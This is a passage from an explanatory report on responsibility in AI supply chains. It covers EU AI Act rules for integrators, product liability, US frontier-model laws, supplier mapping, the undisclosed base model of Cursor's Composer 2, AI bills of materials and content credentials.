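where C is the number of operations used in training. A common estimate of C is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. If the integrator retrains all the weights, N is the same on both sides and cancels out. It then becomes a model provider only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

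If a developer trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens. An integrator that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of language lessons uses less than 0.001% of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

The threshold changes if the integrator doesn't know how much computing was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. For models without systemic risk, it becomes a third of 10²³ operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 700 billion training tokens, a seventh of the threshold in the example. A customer can therefore become a model provider after less training if its supplier keeps its training figures secret.

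An integrator that passes the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the integrator must also assess and reduce the risks of the new model. If it tunes the model through an API, the supplier still holds the weights, and the Commission regards control of the weights as an important sign of which company made the change.

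The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original developer remains responsible for compliance when another company's modification falls below the threshold. It notes an exception for a company that markets the modified model under its own name.

The Commission chose computing because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and made the threshold relative so that it treats small and large models alike. But computing is a poor measure of how much assembly changes a model. LLaVA's developers used eight graphics processors to enable a text-only language model to read pictures, and *SSAM* merges models without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists the reuse of existing components among four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a computing threshold.

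Hacker and Holweg would instead judge a change by its kind. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they count system prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and extensive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. Their approach would cover a change that removes a model's refusals with little compute, but it would be harder to apply because companies would argue about which fine-tuning is minor. The Commission's test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a far-reaching change that takes little compute as creating a new model.

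### Agreements between the companies behind a high-risk system

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general chatbot through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without any technical change to the chatbot, because ranking job applicants is a high-risk use.

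The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments make breaches of either rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

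The rules for open components fit together awkwardly. Developers of free general-purpose language models need a written agreement, unlike developers of free speech recognisers. Yet Article 53 may exempt them from documenting their models for integrators, and they may not know who has downloaded the models. Article 25 doesn't make clear whether a standard licence could serve as the agreement.

Schnurr also shows how a chain of systems can change without anyone having to reassess it. In one example, a hospital connects four vendors' systems. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and its scores influence the anaesthetic doses suggested by the second and the alarm thresholds used on the ward by the third. The fourth helps allocate beds. The first vendor improves its scores for elderly patients through an update it had declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification.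 But the anaesthesia and alarm systems may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, and the alarms may get worse although nobody has changed them.

Orchestrated products may take on high-risk work that nobody planned. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own actions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough on its own. To avoid that classification, the provider of a product like Perplexity Computer would need to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its manuals, advertising and contracts. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers interconnected and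 agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### Marked content and banned images

Article 50(2) applies to generated sound, images, video and text whether or not the system is high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that outputs need a machine-readable mark disclosing that AI generated or manipulated them. The duty falls on the provider of the system, so an integrator can't assume its image supplier has met it. If the supplier marks each image but the integrator's software removes the mark when resizing the image, the finished product doesn't comply.

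The ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December, three days before this was written, also applies to the whole system. It covers products intended to make such images and products that foreseeably and repeatably make them without reasonable safeguards, which could include filters, refusal training and ways to report misuse. An integrator that uses a generator with few limits therefore has to add its own safeguards. Had the ban applied in 2025, it would have given regulators a more direct way to act against Grok than the rules on platform risks.

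### A language tutor made from four suppliers' models

Suppose a European company sells a language tutor that listens, answers, speaks and draws pictures for vocabulary practice. It buys the model for each task from a different supplier.

| | Calls four APIs | Fine-tunes a free, open language model | Also grades school exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's role | Provider of a system | Provider of a system | Provider of a high-risk system |
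| What the language model's supplier owes it | Documentation under Article 53 | Only the public training summary and a copyright policy, unless the model poses systemic risk | Also a written agreement |
| What the speech suppliers owe it | Whatever their contracts promise | Whatever their contracts promise | A written agreement, unless the component is free and open |
| Assessment before sale | None required by the AI Act | None required by the AI Act | A conformity assessment by the company itself |

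If the company only calls APIs and sells to adults studying at home, its main duties under the Act are to tell users they are talking to an AI and to mark the output. The image generator's supplier must also give the company documentation if the supplier's model counts as general-purpose.

A company that fine-tunes an open model won't normally become a model provider. It gains control over the version it uses, but it may lose its right to the supplier's documentation. It would then have to find the model's limitations through its own tests.

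The company has far more duties if the tutor grades exams. It needs a risk management process, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a quality management system. It also has to state in the instructions how accurate the tutor is. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy, and argues that test results for one trained version don't describe the next. The same problem arises when suppliers update their models, because a new recogniser can change pupils' grades even if the grading model stays the same. Schnurr suggests that whether a new underlying model triggers a fresh assessment depends partly on whether the company planned for such changes in the original assessment.

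The interface contracts described earlier fit naturally into the written agreements. The recogniser's supplier could promise a maximum error rate for learners with particular accents and advance notice of any update. The company would still have to test the whole tutor, because a recogniser that meets its target might still invalidate the exam by silently correcting learners' grammar.

The high-risk category includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if a school uses the results only to choose the next lesson. In another of Schnurr's examples, teachers use a general chatbot to draft exercises and sample answers but mark students' work by hand, and it is unclear whether this use is high-risk. If a school used the home version of the tutor to grade exams, the school could become the provider. If the company added a component that inferred pupils' emotions from their voices,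 it generally couldn't sell the tutor for use in schools, because the Act has banned emotion inference there since February 2025.

Assembling the tutor from outside models also changes who supervises it. A national authority oversees the tutor, while the Commission oversees the general-purpose models inside it. If one company or corporate group made both the system and its model, the AI Office would generally supervise both. When a fault arises between the tutor's components, the two authorities may therefore have to share evidence, and neither sees the product as the company that built it does.

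### Defective products under the new directive

The AI Act doesn't by itself entitle an injured user to compensation. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts judge a product against the safety people are entitled to expect, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assessment includes the product's ability to keep learning after release.

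Under the European directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. The component can be software, so a model reached through an API probably qualifies. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the integrator's instructions. Unlike the American component-maker rule, the directive doesn't make liability depend on whether the supplier of a sound part helped to integrate it.

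Suppose a learner asks the tutor how to say that she can't eat peanuts. The language model writes the right sentence, but the synthesiser repeatedly drops the word "not". At a restaurant, she repeats what she heard, has an allergic reaction and suffers €50,000 in damage. If a court finds both the tutor and the synthesiser defective, she can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can usually try to recover money from the other. But an integrator can't if it agreed to waive that right and the software supplier was a small company when it marketed the component.

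The tutor company might argue that it supplied bad information, not a defective product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The learner would answer that the synthesiser failed at its basic task of reading text aloud. Her argument seems stronger than it would be if the language model had written a plausible but mistaken sentence. Courts will have to decide which of these errors count as product defects.

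Evidence is easier to obtain than under the old rules because a court can order companies to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This helps a user who cannot see the transcript or the text sent to the synthesiser.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a pupil who loses a university place because of a wrong grade would have to rely on other law. Developers who release free and open-source software outside any commercial activity aren't liable under the directive, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is.

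### American rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

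SB 53 doesn't cover an integrator that trains no frontier model, however large its business. Computing used for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold for a frontier model, but the developer must have used the required amount itself. A company like Perplexity, which retrains other developers' models, therefore wouldn't become a frontier developer just by adding a little training to a very large model.

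New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also target large frontier developers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. An ordinary integrator should fall outside these laws too.

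These laws address disasters more than everyday faults. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI tutor that misgrades thousands of pupils falls far short of that threshold. Integrators may benefit from what the developers publish, but SB 53 gives them no right to documentation written for their own product.

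Other American law still applies to both kinds of company. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns OpenAI's handling of its own models and may have little bearing on its customers' duties.

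The federal government has described the risks of assembly without regulating them. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI that lists "value chain and component integration" among 12 risks. The category includes untraceable outside components and improperly vetted suppliers. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework on which the profile is based. The instruction didn't cover component integration.

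NIST's profile is voluntary but can have legal effects. Under the AI law Texas passed in 2025, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review may have a defence if it substantially follows the latest version of the profile or a similar framework. This gives an integrator in Texas a reason to vet its suppliers, although no federal rule requires it to.

### Dividing the duties

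The case for putting duties on suppliers is strongest where only they can act, for example by checking the training data or testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But a supplier doesn't know whether its recogniser will be used to take lunch orders or grade exams. *Beyond Training* cites Kontosis's criticism that the AI Act's focus on models leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm when they are used.

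Integrators know how the system will be used, choose which models to combine and hold most of the logs. The Microsoft and Grok cases suggest that the company running a product strongly influences what gets through its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model also supports giving integrators responsibility. Yet a small integrator may have neither the information nor the bargaining power to fulfil it. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for high-risk status would turn many ordinary business users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

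Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, primarily responsible, but have regulators look more closely at the companies behind the AI. Microsoft funded their research and supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. It is both a supplier and an integrator, so its interests don't clearly favor either group.

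Dividing duties by knowledge and control works well for a fault inside one component, but less well for a fault in how components work together, because perhaps nobody knew about it. Suppose the tutor gives lower grades to pupils with a regional accent. The recogniser's supplier knows which accents were rare in its training data, and the tutor company knows where its customers live, but neither has measured the effect on grades. If each company is responsible only for what it knew, the pupils can hold neither responsible.

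The integrator is the best default in such cases, because it chose the components and can test them together. This is fair only if suppliers have to give it the information it needs. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each supplier fill in a standard form about its own model or data, and that software combine the forms to predict whether the whole system complies. The paper cites an EU estimate that reviewing the documents for one AI safety component takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500. The software could quickly find a missing document, but it could find the accent problem only if someone had tested for it.

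The Act's high-risk rules come close to this arrangement because they make the integrator responsible for the system and require suppliers to help. Their weakness is that suppliers can exclude high-risk uses. A supplier that does so may avoid its duty to cooperate under one part of Article 25, and it isn't clear that the rule on written agreements could force it to deal with the integrator. The tutor company might then have to choose the supplier willing to sign, even if another supplier's model would grade the exams more accurately.

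## Who can see which models a product contains and how they are used

Usually only the integrator and the supplier can read the written agreement between them. A customer, a journalist or an injured user may not know that the supplier exists.

### Mapping suppliers from public documents

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much public documents reveal. They started with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Stability AI and the speech company Cartesia. For each developer and each month since November 2022, their software ran Google searches for words such as "partnership" and "licensing" and collected up to 60 results. A language model read each page twice and recorded the type and direction of each relationship it found between organisations. By October 2026 the collection held more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.

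One entry records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they couldn't verify the other four. This suggests the entries are mostly accurate, but checking existing entries can't show how many relationships are missing.

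To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²,

where sᵢ is company i's share of all recorded relationships and N is the number of companies. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same score. For relationships involving models, 1/HHI was about 28, although 1,204 companies appeared. For computing hardware it was 18, with 740 companies. Across all types of relationship, the best-connected tenth of companies held 80% of the links.

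These shares count reported relationships, not sales. Cen and colleagues think revenue would show even more concentration, but starting the search from 36 prominent developers also tends to put those developers at the centre. They take the 28 as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36, but a search that missed almost everyone outside the original 36 would also give a number below 36.

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, although the trend is less clear than their paper suggests. The top tenth's share rose after 2023, but so did 1/HHI, which by their definition means that the links were spreading out. Both can rise when many small companies with one or two links join the network.

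One study looked for chokepoints by sorting organisations into groups that deal mostly with one another, then counting each organisation's partners in other groups. For models, OpenAI had 213 such partners, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104. A failure at OpenAI would therefore affect many parts of the industry, but the count doesn't show how hard OpenAI would be to replace. Perplexity, for example, has switched orchestrators quickly. A little-known speech company could be a worse chokepoint than OpenAI for a hospital that has no alternative supplier.

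Private contracts don't appear on the map unless someone writes about them. In a given month, about 80% of the links are each based on a single document, such as a press release, and could have been missing if it had not been published. The map also links organisations rather than the models inside each product, so it can show that a company buys from OpenAI, but not whether the company's voice agent runs on GPT-5.4 or a cheaper model.

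### What companies in the chain can see

Companies inside these chains often know little more than outsiders. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. An airline that buys a finished voice agent knows the integrator and may know that the language model came from OpenAI, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the speech recogniser's training data.

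Even direct partners have incomplete information about each other. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company can make a reliable risk assessment, because it would have to cover both a model's training and its use. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that each organisation in a chain can add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) but can see only its own.

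Reed and colleagues think companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves mainly to protect commercial confidentiality. Confidentiality can't explain cases like the language tutor that marks down a regional accent, because neither company knows of the problem.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers could check who their customers are, as banks do, and monitor how customers use their models. They acknowledge that these measures reveal only one or two steps of the supply chain. Tracking data as it moves between companies could reveal more, but the chain may change from one request to the next, as it does when an orchestrator chooses the models.

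Hopkins and colleagues express the same limit as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to everything developers made from it. If a developer can see only m steps back, any connection further back is a "hidden interaction". Suppose an integrator generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and checks them with another company's model, and both models were trained partly on captions generated by CogVLM. An integrator that can see only one step back knows both suppliers but not that their models share this source. If the captions misdescribed some object, the generator may draw it wrongly and the checking model may fail to catch the error.

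Information can also deteriorate as companies pass it on. Hopkins and colleagues consider an employer that has to explain why its hiring tool rejected someone, although the tool relies on other companies' models. Each supplier estimates how small changes in its model's input would change the output, and the employer combines the estimates. For a straight chain of d models, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

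aᵈ⁻¹ · e + b · (1 + a + … + aᵈ⁻²),

where e is the error in the first supplier's explanation, and a and b depend on how sensitive the models are and how noisy the estimates are. If a is 2, a chain of four models can multiply the first error by eight and add 7b. The limit grows exponentially only if a is greater than 1.

In simulations with small networks and invented data, explanations for longer chains differed more from those computed with access to every model. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more to get a different result. An employer that can call every model could avoid the problem by testing the whole chain, but each explanation might take hundreds or thousands of queries.

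A second experiment shows how a supplier's unseen choice can limit its customers. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, some starting from base models trained to treat two groups of pictures alike. The more strictly this rule was applied to the base model, the less accurate the adapted models were at a given level of fairness. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers retrained only each model's last layer. But an integrator that didn't know about the rule would see the lower accuracy without knowing why.

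### Getting a fault put right

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how limited visibility affects people seeking redress. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' notes and another's to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription less accurate for certain medical terms spoken in certain accents, and the sepsis model begins to miss patients.

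| Remedy | What it does | In the hospital example | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stops the harm | The hospital stops using the sepsis model | That the model is missing patients |
| Repair | Corrects the fault | The transcription company fixes its update | That the transcripts caused the errors |
| Reparation | Compensates for the harm | Patients or the sepsis company claim damages | Which company was responsible |
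| Prevention | Stops it happening again | The companies test updates together | That the other company exists |

The sepsis company may never have heard of the transcription company. If the hospital switches to a different sepsis model, the new one may receive the same faulty transcripts. A company that supplied everything could trace the fault more easily but would have less reason to admit it. The study uses a hypothetical case and doesn't measure how often redress fails. It warns that injured people may be sent from one support channel to another, much as Microsoft's security desk sent Shane Jones to OpenAI's website.

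### A coding model with an unnamed base

An integrator may know where its model came from and still not disclose it. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement didn't mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer found the model's identifier in the tool's network traffic. Users can't check this way if a product calls its models only from the integrator's own servers.

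Cursor then confirmed the origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, or about nine times the European Commission's threshold for becoming the provider of a new model. Robinson's figure supports Cursor's claim to have done substantial work of its own, but it doesn't explain why the announcement didn't mention the base.

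Kimi K2.5's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, the model's developer, Moonshot, first raised concerns about a possible breach, then confirmed that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts the model. Moonshot therefore seemed unsure at first how Cursor was using its model. Cursor later described its training method in a paper, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

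Composer writes code, so this isn't a multimodal case. But an integrator could rename a downloaded image or speech model in the same way.

### A list of ingredients

A software bill of materials is a list of the parts in a program. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI version, which adds to the list for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out the contents of the ordinary list.

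The AI list has seven parts. One describes the list itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its measured performance. The system part names the components and shows how data moves between them and any outside services. These are some of the entries for each model.

| Entry | What it would show for Composer 2 or the airline's voice agent |
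|---|---|
| Producer | Moonshot and Cursor, since the entry can cover both original training and fine-tuning |
| Description | That Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, and its known limitations |
| Version | Which release of GPT-5.4 the voice agent uses, or "unknown" if OpenAI doesn't say |
| Hash | A short code computed from the model file, which changes if the file changes |
| Licence | The conditions attached to using Kimi K2.5 |

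A completed list would have revealed Composer 2's origin to anyone who received it. An integrator that downloads a model can recompute the hash to check that the weights are the same. A customer that uses a model through an API has no file to check and must trust the supplier.

A hospital's security team could use such a list to check whether a newly reported flaw affects any of its products. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the guidance, though voluntary, to influence purchasing, supplier contracts and incident response. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance will probably change as AI develops.

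Few organisations seem to produce complete lists yet. daily.dev's *Is 2026 the year AI bills of materials get real* calls adoption "largely aspirational" because most organisations lack sufficiently detailed data. This source is a brief summary, not a survey, but the accountability horizon gives reason to expect the same, since an integrator can't list what its supplier hasn't disclosed.

### A history attached to each file

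A bill of materials lists what a product contains, but not which models made a particular video, such as a short one that combines an AI-generated picture with synthetic narration. Content credentials can provide some of that information. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

| Step | What the software records |
|---|---|
| 1. An image generator makes the picture | A statement that AI created it, with a hash of the picture and the supplier's digital signature |
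| 2. A speech synthesiser makes the narration | The same kind of record, if the synthesiser supports the standard |
| 3. An editing program combines the files | A list of both files as "ingredients", with any records they carry, and the edits made |
| 4. The editor exports the video | A hash of the finished video and a new signature |
| 5. A viewer opens the video | Nothing new; the viewer's software checks the signatures and hashes |

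If someone changes the video after the fourth step without updating the record, the hashes no longer match. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed material since, but not that the signer told the truth. The record can also have gaps. If a language model wrote the script and a person pasted it into the synthesiser, the text probably carried no credentials, and the finished video's history won't include that model.

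The whole record is easily lost, because screenshots and screen recordings don't copy it and websites often discard it when they compress uploaded files. Developers can add an invisible watermark that lets software look up a stored copy of the record, but this works only if the watermark survives and the viewer's software can locate that copy. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a video is genuine or fake.

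Companies that make content have adopted credentials faster than those that distribute it. OpenAI began attaching them to ChatGPT's pictures in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phone has attached them to photographs since 2025. In October 2025, The Washington Post tested eight social platforms by uploading a video with credentials from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The test shows that a supplier's credentials may not reach the audience, though one video can't establish how platforms treat all files.

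### Misuse divided among suppliers

People who want to hide their use of AI have no reason to keep these records, so it is largely up to the suppliers to detect such use. In spring 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial influence operation had used Claude to run more than 100 false social media personas, write prompts for image generators and judge the pictures. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 described a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a Chinese influence operator had also used different models at different stages.

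When a political campaign uses models from several companies, each company sees different evidence. The company behind the language model may see one customer writing political comments under 100 names, which looks suspicious, while the company behind the image generator may see only 100 requests for ordinary portraits. The published cases come from companies that saw enough to act, so we can't tell from them how often a campaign goes unnoticed because no company sees enough of it.

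In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members could use each other's warnings to connect the comments with the portraits, but a small speech company outside the group may not receive them. The developer of a downloaded model could not respond to a warning by closing the user's account, because the model runs on the user's own computer and requires no account.

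### How much to disclose, and to whom

Integrators have good reason to keep their prompts, training data and rules for choosing between models secret, because a competitor who knew them could copy the product more easily. They have less reason to hide the models' names, since a determined user may discover them anyway, as happened to Cursor. A company may still prefer not to name a supplier whose reputation or nationality could put customers off, but those customers have an interest in knowing who the supplier is.

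The security arguments for and against publishing a list of components are more evenly balanced. A public list helps a hospital find products with a newly discovered flaw, but it also helps attackers find them. Giving the list to customers in confidence keeps most of the benefit, although users and researchers then can't check it.

Tracing misuse can conflict with privacy. To trace a campaign that uses several suppliers' models, companies may have to compare account information, and a mistaken match could lead several of them to ban an innocent person. They can reduce the privacy risk by sharing identifying details of suspicious accounts instead of whole conversations. Content credentials threaten privacy less because they can identify the tool that made a file without identifying the person who used it.

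People may also ask which organisations received their personal data, according to a ruling by the EU's highest court that Cobbe and colleagues describe. If the company doesn't know, it can name only categories of recipients. A caller to the airline might then learn only that "speech technology providers" received the recording, and wouldn't know to contact Deepgram.

These conflicts become easier to manage if different people get different information, as European law already gives regulators more than it gives integrators. Users could learn which companies' models a product contains. Business customers could also get the versions and advance notice of changes, and an investigator could get the logs of a particular failure. An integrator that can't find out a model's origin or version could say so, as the G7 guidance recommends for missing version numbers. A hospital that saw "unknown" beside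 its transcription model would at least have a reason to ask about the model before the next update.
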